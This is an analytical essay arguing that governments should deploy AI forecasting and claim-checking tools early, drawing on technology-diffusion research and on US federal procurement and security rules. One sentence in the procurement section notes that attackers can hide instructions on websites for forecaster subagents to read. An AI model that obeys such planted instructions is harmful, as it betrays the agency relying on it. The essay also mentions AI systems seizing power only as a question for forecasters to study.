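# Adoption Lag and Trust-Building as Reasons to Deploy Epistemic AI Early

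## The argument for deploying early

Epistemic AI is AI that people build or use to find out what is true, forecast events or reason about decisions. It includes specialised forecasting programs, as well as an ordinary chatbot when a civil servant uses it to check a claim. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "epistemic agents" for systems that pursue epistemic goals on their own and shape what a society knows. Epistemic AI is a wider category because it includes tools that only answer when asked.

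Since 2024, a small group of writers, many of them connected with the research organization Forethought, has argued that governments, AI companies and other institutions should start using epistemic AI tools well before the most dangerous phase of AI development, even though later tools will be better. They reason that institutions take years to adopt a tool and learn how far to trust it.

### Three kinds of tool

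AI forecasters are the most developed kind of epistemic AI. A forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through a long research process and lets it delegate parts of the question to subagents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, made by the company FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and there is no routine national count of infections.

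Claim checkers work on statements people have already made. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes one program that would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet and another that would highlight persuasive but misleading sentences. In an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, whose software helps people interpret scientific literature, proposed a similar tool for assessing people. A label beside each social media account would summarize how truthful its owner tends to be, based on, say, 300 past claims that the software had found and checked.

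A strategy adviser explores what might follow from a choice. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) outlines a version in which the user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system identifies the main actors, simulates the situation hundreds of times while a "game-master" model determines the effects of each move, and reports the common outcomes and the points in the simulations that determined them. Users will learn how far to trust a forecaster much sooner than they can for a strategy adviser, because they can check a forecast about next month next month but must wait until 2030 to check a scenario about that year.

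### Lead time and the need date

The need date is the deadline for the decision that a tool should inform. Adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given group using it. Lead time is the time from the decision to deploy a tool until an institution can rely on it appropriately for important decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

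Lead time therefore continues after the first day of use. Part of it is spent on integration, which means fitting the tool into an institution's approvals, data, procedures and staff roles. Staff also have to discover the tool's failure modes, the errors it repeatedly makes under identifiable conditions. Meanwhile, the tool has to build up a track record of past judgements, each scored against what happened.

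Suppose a ministry must decide in January 2030 whether to permit a new class of AI system, and it needs three years to get from approving a forecasting tool to relying on it well. It has to start by January 2027, with the tools available then. In general, deployment has to start by the date of need minus the lead time. The forecasts that matter are those available in January 2030, and the ministry can switch to better versions along the way. This example assumes that most of what the staff learn about the old version still holds for the new one, since otherwise the three years of experience would not help.

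### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will make important decisions about AI by some need date.
2. Good epistemic tools could improve those decisions.
3. A tool improves a decision only if the people who decide use it and trust it appropriately.
4. Use and appropriate trust take a long time to build.
5. Nobody can compress part of that time later, even with better AI and more money.
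6. Therefore deployment should start before the tools are at their best.

The evidence for the first premise is a set of forecasts about AI progress and the choices it will force on people. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas* (January 2024), wanted good AI advice on how likely AI systems are to seize power, how nations could coordinate during very rapid AI progress, and how to treat digital minds. The Elicit talk roughly estimates the time available as perhaps six to twelve months between AI taking over much of AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. That is one speaker's guess, given to an audience that already expected fast progress. The decisions also fall at different times, so the advice is needed by many different dates.

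Tests of forecasting accuracy are relevant to the second premise, that the tools could help. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup of the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same article cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI systems were as accurate as superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says the tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

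Those questions mostly ask whether something will happen, but a government weighing a rule on AI wants to know what will happen if it adopts the rule. The record on such conditional questions is much thinner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The experts the blogger consulted expected gradual improvement but still placed AI below the top superforecasters. The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. The tools are therefore least proven on the questions that matter most to the argument for deploying early. Forethought replies that the usual alternative is intuition and pundit commentary,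 which even a mediocre forecaster might improve on.

The relevant evidence for the third premise, that a tool has to be in use and appropriately trusted, comes from historical cases in which an institution had an accurate tool and did not use it, and cases in which people made errors by following a tool. *Telling the Future* suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. Finnveden did not know which way people would err in trusting AI, so he proposed surveys to find out. People might trust AI too much by default, or they might judge it about right without help.

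Studies of how quickly organizations adopt technology bear on the fourth premise. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government has to build capacity in advance because, even with quick procurement, an agency must train staff, hire and vet specialists, and update complex, sensitive systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up but that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one company founder says hedge funds are the first to buy AI forecasts because they act fast when they see money in something. Governments lack that profit motive, although one forecasting startup, Mantic, has already worked for the British government.

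The argument depends most on the fifth premise. If institutions could shrink the whole lead time to a few weeks once better AI arrived, they would lose little by waiting, however slowly they adopt things today. Evidence on this premise has to separate work that more computing power and AI labour can speed up, such as writing software, from work that has to wait for people or events. The COVID-19 vaccines show why this distinction matters. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours in September 2025, uses them to illustrate how long a usable technology can go without reaching the public. Scientists had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The last stretch, under the pressure of a pandemic, took less than a year, so the case also shows how much of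 a lag an emergency can remove.

### How the argument developed

In January 2024, Finnveden asked why anyone should work on AI and epistemics now rather than later. One of his answers was that trust takes a long time to build. Anyone who wants people to trust a certain kind of institution many years from now may need to get it running immediately, and whoever fills a niche first may keep a lasting advantage. He imagined a research group that would use the strongest AI to review evidence the way GiveWell does for charities, and would win trust by publishing its full reasoning. He also imagined a non-partisan government agency modeled on the Congressional Budget Office.

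The same essay gives another reason for haste, which would apply even if an institution could learn to trust a tool in a week. People do not yet know which side AI-based methods will support in existing controversies, so they may be willing to agree now that such methods deserve weight. Once the methods produce unwelcome answers, those who dislike the answers will have a motive to deny that the methods are reliable.

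Finnveden's second essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024), put more stress on demonstration. He expected AI companies and governments to have the best access to the strongest models and to make the decisions he cared about most. He wanted them to see early what the tools could do, so that they would invest and prepare. He recommended getting AI forecasting services to work with important actors "as soon as (or even before)" the services work well. He also counted an earlier start on a track record as a benefit.

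He had doubts about much of this. The models of 2024 might not be good enough to help an AI company, or might need much labour that would not carry over to later models. Working with governments might involve so much friction that improving the tools elsewhere first would be better, though he held that view weakly. He also gave a reason to expect a shorter adoption lag than history suggests. He guessed that human forecasting has not caught on because professions change their habits slowly, whereas people already expect to measure AI numerically and will have strong incentives to switch to it once it clearly beats the experts.

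*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (Forethought, March 2025), proposes removing obstacles to adoption in advance, by building interfaces and privacy protections, establishing a trusted brand and preparing key institutions, so that an application comes into use as soon as the underlying models can support it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought even a small gain in time could matter, because it might make a protective capability available before the danger it is meant to address. This is the mildest form of the argument. It supports preparation more directly than deployment, because a ministry can put its data and purchasing rules in order without relying on any immature tool.

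In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought expects adoption and trust to become a bottleneck as AI automates development. It recommends getting early versions into use even if they are "not yet very good", because use builds familiarity and provides feedback from real work. The recommendation covers only applications for which adoption is the main constraint, and Forethought's examples vary in this respect. A powerful forecaster should win users through its track record, so Forethought would focus near-term effort there on data. It sees a possible case for driving early adoption of tools that track misinformation. For AI that does conceptual research, it worries that adoption may come too easily, because even experts struggle to tell a good answer from a satisfying one.

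All these texts come from a small circle. The 80,000 Hours profile draws extensively on Forethought's 2025 article, and Finnveden, Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob helped with the Elicit talk. The agreement among the texts is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right. None of them includes measurements of how long an institution takes to learn to rely on a tool.

### Building early and collecting data early

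Writers often conflate the argument for deploying early with two others. One is that somebody must build the tools early. 80,000 Hours argues for this on the grounds that few projects are doing so, that the market has little reason to produce some of the tools, such as those for ethical reasoning, and that waiting might deliver good tools only after AI has reached human level in every area. This argument is about when tools exist. It would still hold if every institution adopted new tools overnight, even though there would then be no case for deploying early. Startups are now building strong forecasters for profit, which weakens the case for building them as a public service but doesn't shorten the time a ministry needs to adopt them.

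The other argument is that some tools will need training data that takes calendar time to gather. Forethought gives the example of recording researchers' internal discussions so that a later system can learn to do their kind of work, and it doubts that more AI labour would speed up such collection in proportion. Finnveden's August 2024 essay makes a similar point about experiments on which arguments lead people toward the truth. Researchers can take a model that has seen only old data and test it on events it does not know about, but they cannot do the same with a person, so experiments on people may have to start soon. Both kinds of work can go ahead without any institution adopting a tool. The data argument resembles the fifth premise because both rest on processes that happen at human speed, but showing that data collection is slow does not show that trust is slow to build.

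### The main objections

Premature deployment, or putting a tool into consequential use before it is reliable enough, could damage trust that is hard to regain. People could also keep trusting an early tool that doesn't deserve it because they trusted it first, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. Waiting would also bring better tools, perhaps soon, since Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

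## How long technologies take to spread, and why

Research on how technologies spread bears on the fourth premise, that use and appropriate trust take a long time to build. Sociologists and economists have done this research since the 1940s, mostly by counting who used what and when. They have learned a good deal about use but much less about whether users' trust was appropriate. Most of their examples are physical things such as seeds, ships and telephones, so applying the findings to a forecasting program takes some care.

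### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yields roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. Companies began selling it on a substantial scale in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Griliches fitted growth curves to its spread in each US state and crop-reporting district. He reported in a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), that the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere. The share rose slowly at first, fastest at about the midpoint, and slowly again as it neared its final level. Farm machines, and new drugs among doctors, spread in the same pattern.

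Griliches described each curve by its starting date, its speed and its final level, and looked for the causes of each. He dated the start to the year when farmers planted 10% of an area's corn land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Most of that gap came from the supply of seed rather than from Southern farmers. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality, and good ones for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets. A ministry may likewise be late to use an AI forecaster because startups are selling to hedge funds and nobody has built a version that works with the ministry's data.

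Once seed was available, Iowa's farmers also switched faster than Alabama's. The percentage gain was about the same everywhere, so a farmer who had been getting 50 bushels an acre gained up to 10, while one getting 20 gained up to 4. Griliches thought farmers switched faster when the gain was large because they had a stronger motive and noticed the gain sooner. He compared the farmer to a statistician who samples until the answer is clear, which takes more samples when the difference is small or the results vary a lot. Almost no farmer planted his whole crop with hybrids the first time he tried them.

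The final level of adoption also varied. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt used hybrids on nearly all their corn land, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had settled at about 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and the seed did not pay for itself on much of the land, so some of the farmers who never switched were right not to.

Griliches concluded that profit explained most of the differences between areas, but he allowed that education, personality and social position might still explain which farmers adopted first. A particular ministry is a single adopter, so the corn curves, which are smooth because they average many farmers, are less help in predicting when it will adopt a forecaster.

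### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers studied how people perceive an innovation. In *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, a chapter of his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, he named five perceptions that affect how fast it spreads:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what people do now
- compatibility with their values, past experience and needs
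- complexity, or how hard they find it to understand and use
- trialability, or how easily they can experiment with it on a limited scale
- observability, or how visible its results are to others

Complexity slows adoption, while relative advantage, compatibility, trialability and observability speed it. In the studies Rogers reviewed, these five attributes together accounted for 49 to 87% of the variation in the speed of adoption. Tornatzky and Klein reviewed 75 studies and found the strongest evidence for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for trialability and observability.

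An AI forecaster does badly on observability. A farmer could plant hybrid and ordinary corn in neighbouring fields and compare them at harvest. An official who acts on a forecast of 30% sees only one outcome, which is consistent with either a good or a bad forecast, and she never sees what would have happened if she had relied on her own judgement. Rogers noted that innovations consisting mainly of information tend to spread more slowly than equipment because there is less to see. He found a similar difficulty with measures that prevent harm, such as low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance (*The diffusion of innovations perspective*, 2010), and attributed their slow spread partly to the delay before any reward (*Diffusion of preventive innovations*, 2002). Much of the value of better judgement also comes from preventing mistakes.

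An analyst can try an AI forecaster this afternoon by asking it one question, without changing anything else in the ministry. But she can't judge the answer until the question resolves, which can take longer than the season the farmer waited for his result. She can test the forecaster sooner by asking many questions about next month, provided that accuracy on those is a good guide to accuracy on the longer-range questions she cares about.

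The remaining attributes depend more on the office. Typing a question is simple, but it is hard to judge whether the reasons behind a 7% forecast are sound. Probabilities fit more easily into the work of a weather service than into that of a minister's office that expects a firm recommendation. Tournament results are some evidence of relative advantage, but officials who have never scored their own forecasts have no baseline to compare them with. A claim checker that links to its evidence is easier to assess than a forecaster, because the user can open the link and look, and a strategy adviser is harder to assess than either.

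Rogers also expected organizations to adopt more slowly than individuals, and to take longer when more people are involved in the decision. American towns began adding fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when the public voted. This suggests one official with authority over a small budget could start using an AI forecaster long before a committee approved it for the whole department.

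Organizations sometimes adopt expensive technology quickly. CAT scanners, which build detailed images from X-rays taken at many angles, cost over half a million dollars each, yet the number in American hospitals and clinics rose from six in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980. Any doctor could see that the pictures were better, federal health programs reimbursed much of the cost, and some hospitals may have bought a scanner for the prestige. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the scanners had spread without detailed proof that they were safe and effective. A tool can thus spread widely before its users have learned much about its limits, and for epistemic AI, the time needed to learn them is part of the lead time.

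### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed the effect of imitation as an equation, which he tested on sales of eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F(t) be the fraction of a group that has adopted a product by time t. Among those who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption is

p + qF(t)

Here p is the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do, and q is the strength of imitation. Since only a fraction 1 − F remains to be won over, the fraction of the whole group that has adopted grows at the rate

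dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

If nobody has adopted at the start, the time needed to reach a given F is

t = ln[(1 + qF/p) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

A group of government agencies with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year starts out adopting at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have the tool, the rest adopt at 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. About 15% have adopted after three years, half after about 6.5 years and 90% after about 11.8. Doubling q cuts the time to reach half to about 4.2 years, and doubling p instead cuts it to about 4.8.

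These values are illustrative and imply fairly quick adoption. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, reports average estimates of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. For developed countries, the averages are 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. With those averages, adoption takes about 12 years to reach the halfway point, nearly twice as long as with the illustrative values, because so few people adopt without an example to follow.

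The model gives some support to the case for early deployment, because a few early users could speed up adoption by the rest. In the first example, the agencies take about 2.3 years to reach 10% adoption. If someone persuaded a tenth of them to adopt on the first day, every later date would come about 2.3 years sooner, and half would have the tool after about 4.3 years.

That saving depends on the assumptions of the basic Bass model. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, lists them along with ways to relax them. In the basic version, everyone in the group can influence everyone else, everyone eventually adopts, and hearing from a user only ever makes adoption more likely. The first assumption does not hold for intelligence agencies that keep their methods secret, and the last does not hold if an early user has a bad experience, which could slow adoption by the others.

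### Lags between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, using data from 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The 45 years is an estimate, since nobody recorded when each country first used each technology. Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from the shape of the growth curves. In their model, use grows quickly just after adoption and then settles toward a steady trend, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent start. Their 2008 working version uses American steam and motor ships as an example. The first steamboat in the United States was patented in 1788, and the later growth of the fleet fits a start in 1813, a lag of 25 years. In that version, Comin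 and Hobijn left out a little under a third of the cases because the estimated adoption dates were more than ten years before the invention.

The working version puts the mean adoption lag at 47 years and the median at 35; the mean is higher because a few technologies spread very slowly. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that this trend began well before the digital era.

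*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by the World Intellectual Property Organization economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, later extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The mean lag was 41 years, with lags ranging from 117 years for spinning machinery to 2 for 4G mobile networks. Differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries did.

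The technologies that the WIPO economists added show why it would be hasty to extend the trend to AI and expect lags of a year or less.

| Technology | Event that starts the clock | What the data measure | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | Electricity generated | 56 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | Vehicles in stock | 37 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | Electricity generated | 23 |
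| 2G | Network launch in Finland, 1991 | People within coverage | 8 |
| 3G | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | People within coverage | 7 |
| 4G | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | People within coverage | 2 |

Some of the acceleration is surely real, since the trend is visible in much older technologies too, but the last few entries exaggerate it. Solar power's lag is measured from laboratory work done decades before most people could buy a panel, while 4G's is measured from a time when a company was already selling it, and people count as covered even if they don't own a phone. The data also end in 2023, too early to show a 40-year lag for a technology launched in 2009. Whether AI will spread faster still is disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it a "normal technology", expect it to take decades.

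### First use and depth of use

A country can adopt a technology early and use very little of it. Economists therefore separate first use from intensity of use, which is how much adopters use the technology. Vietnam, for example, had personal computers well before 1994, but it didn't have as many per person as the United States had in 1980 until that year. For a ministry adopting an AI forecasting tool, first use might be the day it buys ten licences, and intensity would be the share of its important decisions for which somebody consults the tool and considers the answer.

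Adoption lags and intensity of use can move in opposite directions. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies and finds that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed over 200 years, while the gap in intensity widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. The S-curve also describes intensity poorly. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies and finds that their spread no longer followed the usual S once the data included how much each adopter used them. Use per adopter can keep growing even after the share of adopters reaches its limit of 100%.

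The economic historian Paul David explained one such delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison's company opened its first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity kept the shafts and belts and put electric motors in the engine's place, which saved some fuel but little else.

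The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings with no overhead shafts to support. These changes required new factories, and engineers and architects who knew how to design them. Owners had little reason to scrap an old plant that still made money. The productivity gains from electrification showed up mainly in the 1920s.

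Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a technology with many uses needs complementary investments, such as new procedures and trained staff, before it pays off fully. Firms spend money and working hours on these investments, but national accounts largely fail to count the results as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Once the procedures and skills bring in revenue, it becomes too high, because the statistics still leave out the assets behind that revenue. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. They estimate that counting the hidden investments connected with research, software and computers would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

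An agency could go through a similar dip in productivity. In the first year, its analysts would spend time learning to write questions that have clear answers, recording forecasts and working out who should see them. Reviewers at the end of that year could easily count the time and money spent but would struggle to find the benefits, and they might cancel the project. This is a reason to start well before the agency needs the forecasts. Starting early may not be enough, though, since the factory owners who bought electric motors but kept their belts were early too. An agency would repeat their mistake if it pasted AI forecasts into the same memo, for the same meeting, where the same people had already made up their minds.

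### From countries to a single agency

The average of 41 or 45 years is a poor guide to how long a ministry will need. It is measured from invention, and years can pass before anyone can buy the product. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that this gap was long for consumer durables, and that products with a longer gap also took longer to reach peak sales. For a ministry choosing a forecaster that is already on the market, those years have passed, which makes the average too long. The average is too short in another respect, because a country counts as an adopter while most of its organizations still don't use the technology, and a particular ministry may be among the last to adopt it. There is no standard way to convert the national figures into an estimate for one ministry.

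The samples also leave out failures. The WIPO economists chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts from the Bass model have a "success bias" for the same reason, and say that little is known about the sales of innovations that failed. A curve fitted to telephones and tractors can show how a successful technology spreads, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. Supporters of early deployment therefore cannot assume that epistemic AI is at the start of a curve that leads to wide adoption, because its adoption might level off at 5%.

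Even technologies that are plainly better than what they replace normally take time to spread after they become available. The lag ranges from a few years to more than a century, and much of its length depends on how much else has to change before the technology is worth having. This supports the fourth premise, but only as it applies to use. The evidence is compatible with the three-year estimate in the ministry example, but it is also compatible with estimates of one year or ten.

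The evidence is more mixed for the fifth premise, that part of the lead time can't be shortened later. Griliches's farmers switched faster where the gain was larger, so a much better forecaster in 2029 might win over officials much faster than today's would. But even the farmers with the most to gain had to wait for a harvest, and a better forecaster would not automatically speed up the complementary changes in a ministry, which involve people, rules and budgets.

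## From purchase to daily use in governments and AI companies

National averages don't show where a single office gets stuck. The US federal government is a good example to study because many of its rules, audits and lists of AI projects are public. Suppose a policy office in a civilian agency wants an AI forecaster, and a startup sells one whose scaffold runs on another company's language model. The office needs eight things before forecasts regularly reach decision-makers.

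| Step | What goes in | What comes out | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorization | The vendor's audit evidence and the agency's own assessment | Permission to run the tool | At once |
| Procurement | Requirements, market research, and bids or an existing contract | A signed contract | At once, alongside the security work |
| Data access | Privacy review and terms on who owns what | A set of files the tool may read | After authorization, with terms settled in the contract |
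| Pilot | Real questions, a few analysts and their own forecasts | Scored answers and a list of errors | After authorization and contract; before data access if public information is enough |
| Training | Staff time and examples from the pilot | Analysts who can write and read forecasts | Alongside the pilot |
| A place in a memo or meeting | Agreement from whoever runs it | A fixed moment when someone reads the forecast | Talks can start during the pilot |
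| Budget line | A cost estimate | Money for later years | About 18 months before the fiscal year |
| Owner | A named official with time for the job | Someone who renews, checks and defends the tool | At once |

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires authorization before deployment. The order of the other steps mostly follows from their prerequisites.

### Permission, contract and data

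A cloud service normally has to pass FedRAMP, a government-wide security review run by the General Services Administration (GSA), before agencies use it. GSA (2025) reported that authorization times fell from an average of over a year in mid-2024 to about five weeks by August 2025, after the program cut documentation and automated some checks. GSA also gave priority to AI services that could meet the requirements within two months of qualifying. On the older route, FedRAMP was processing agencies' packages faster than its 30-day target (FedRAMP, 2025).

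The office may still wait longer than five weeks, because the vendor must first assemble its evidence and the agency must make its own decision. Assembling the evidence has become easier for startups. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) announced for August 2026, a company can apply for the entry-level certificate, Class A, with a standard commercial security audit. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. The higher classes have been slower to start. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full new process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one.

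A forecaster also raises security problems that an ordinary chatbot may not, because it sends subagents to read websites, where an attacker can hide instructions to them. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an advocacy brief that favours faster adoption, reports that some agencies are delaying or abandoning AI agents because they have no authoritative guidance on such risks. The underlying model will also change every few months, and Brookings notes that a major change to a system typically triggers a new assessment.

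Procurement can take much longer than the security review. The most detailed recent evidence is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), in which Congress's auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the auditors that a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years to award. The leaders blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and the officials gave two years as a possible duration, not an average.

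An office can avoid most of that wait by ordering through an existing contract, such as the government-wide agreements GSA signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. But the office then gets terms that somebody else negotiated. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines. They then found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. That would be a serious loss for an office buying a forecaster, because the office wants the vendor to keep scoring it.

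Newer rules address part of this problem. A GSA contract clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, covers purchases of language models that handle government data. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the vendor must report within seven days any material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, and the government can suspend use at any time. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a vendor may be responsible even for a model it does not control. The startup would therefore depend on the model company to learn what had changed. An update that improves the forecasts on average but introduces errors in new places might not count as a degradation, so the office would still have to check each version itself.

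The next step is getting access to internal data, and there seems to be no published figure for how long that takes. The contract terms matter as much as the technology. Another FEMA team, which uses AI to assess disaster damage, could not share the results with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it signed the contract. A policy office that wants other departments to read its forecasts should settle these rights in its own contract. It also has to protect its questions, because anyone who sees an agency ask how a particular country would respond to a particular sanction learns something about what the agency is considering. The GSA clause now uses the term "government usage context" for this kind of information.

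Using AI for classified work is harder still. The American military command for the Middle East ran short of classified computing power for AI in 2025 and acquired 28 advanced chips, while commercial data centers were installing tens of thousands. A forecaster on a classified network would also lose access to the open web, where it does most of its research. The office can most easily start with questions that it can ask openly and that public information can answer.

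### From a pilot to a standing role

A pilot needs authorization and a contract, but it can start before the AI has access to every internal file. Its length depends on the questions, since forecasts of events three months away can't be scored for at least three months. Analysts should record their own forecasts on the same questions at the same time, to provide a baseline.

Brookings found that nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known status in the 2025 federal inventories were still in a pilot or had not reached deployment. This may be partly because many projects are new. But the technologists Brookings interviewed also described a cautious, hierarchical culture, and several who had expanded a pilot said a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Of the projects that reached full deployment and gave details of their development, 72% involved contractors, compared with roughly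 half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but struggle to run it at scale.

Training can go on during the pilot and should use the pilot's mistakes as examples. Agencies often lose these lessons. GAO found that none of the four agencies it examined systematically collected lessons from AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. A second office buying the same forecaster might have to rediscover the same failure modes.

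The forecast then has to become part of the office's routine. A weekly memo might list three probabilities, last week's values and the reason for any large change, and the official chairing the Monday meeting might have to say whether she agrees. This step costs almost nothing, and purchasing rules don't prevent it. It can still fail if the chair does not want it or the forecast arrives too late. There is no published estimate of how long an office takes to change a habit like this.

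Someone also has to be responsible for the tool. That person follows up on late questions, notices when a new version behaves differently, and argues for funding when budgets tighten. Without such a person, even an accurate system is at risk, as with the US intelligence agencies' prediction market, which never had a permanent institutional home.

The budget cycle is the least flexible part of the timetable. Brookings reports that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, which starts on October 1. Planning for the year that starts in October 2028 therefore begins around April 2027. If a pilot ends in June 2027 and the office waits for the result before asking for money, it has to join the next round in April 2028. It would then get its budget line in October 2029, about 28 months after the pilot ended. The office could ask earlier, but somebody would have to vouch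 for the tool before the evidence was in. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for such projects, can provide money in the meantime, though applicants complain about the paperwork and generally have to repay the money.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the ministry that starts in January 2027 and must decide in January 2030. On the slow route, a US agency signs a new contract in January 2029 and finishes a six-month pilot that June. If it then waits for a budget line for the tool, the money arrives in October 2031, almost two years after the decision. On the fast route, the agency orders an authorized product through an existing contract in January 2027, finishes the pilot by July and pays from its current budget until the new line arrives. Its analysts have two and a half years with the tool before the decision. The six-month pilot length is an assumption, and neither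 route includes delays over data.

This comparison complicates the fifth premise, that part of the lead time can't be shortened later. New rules have already shortened the security review, and a government in a hurry could do the same for contracts and budgets. AI could also draft much of the paperwork. But a question that takes three months to resolve would still take three months. Reforms also take time. GSA had authorized the first services in a pilot of the faster security process by mid-2025, but the first full Class C certificate came more than a year later.

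### What the adoption figures count

Vaintrob distinguishes staff who use an AI assistant for their own tasks from institutions that rebuild a process around AI. Most adoption figures describe the first group.

Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43% of American public employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector. Only 21% of public employees used it daily or several times a week, compared with 25% of private ones. The public figures include state as well as federal employees. Government's greater share of desk jobs also raises them, so they don't show that a government analyst uses AI more than a similar analyst at a company.

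The federal inventories count AI projects rather than the people who use them. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, up from 710 uses at 21 agencies in 2023. Large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, and small agencies listed five. The counts are inconsistent because some agencies entered the same tool several times for different offices, and a few entered ordinary statistical software. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report, although they are among the most likely buyers of an AI forecasting tool.

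The "high-impact" category is the closest the inventories come to counting AI that shapes decisions. It covers uses whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The inventories listed 445 such uses in 2025, about 12% of the total, and many concern health care or law enforcement. A forecast that an official reads alongside other advice would rarely be the principal basis for a decision, so the office could probably leave it out of this category and avoid the extra testing and monitoring requirements. Agencies already interpret the category differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency excluded tools whose output was not the principal basis, while the border agency included some whose output was not the sole basis. The inventories don't show how many policy offices consult an AI forecast before deciding.

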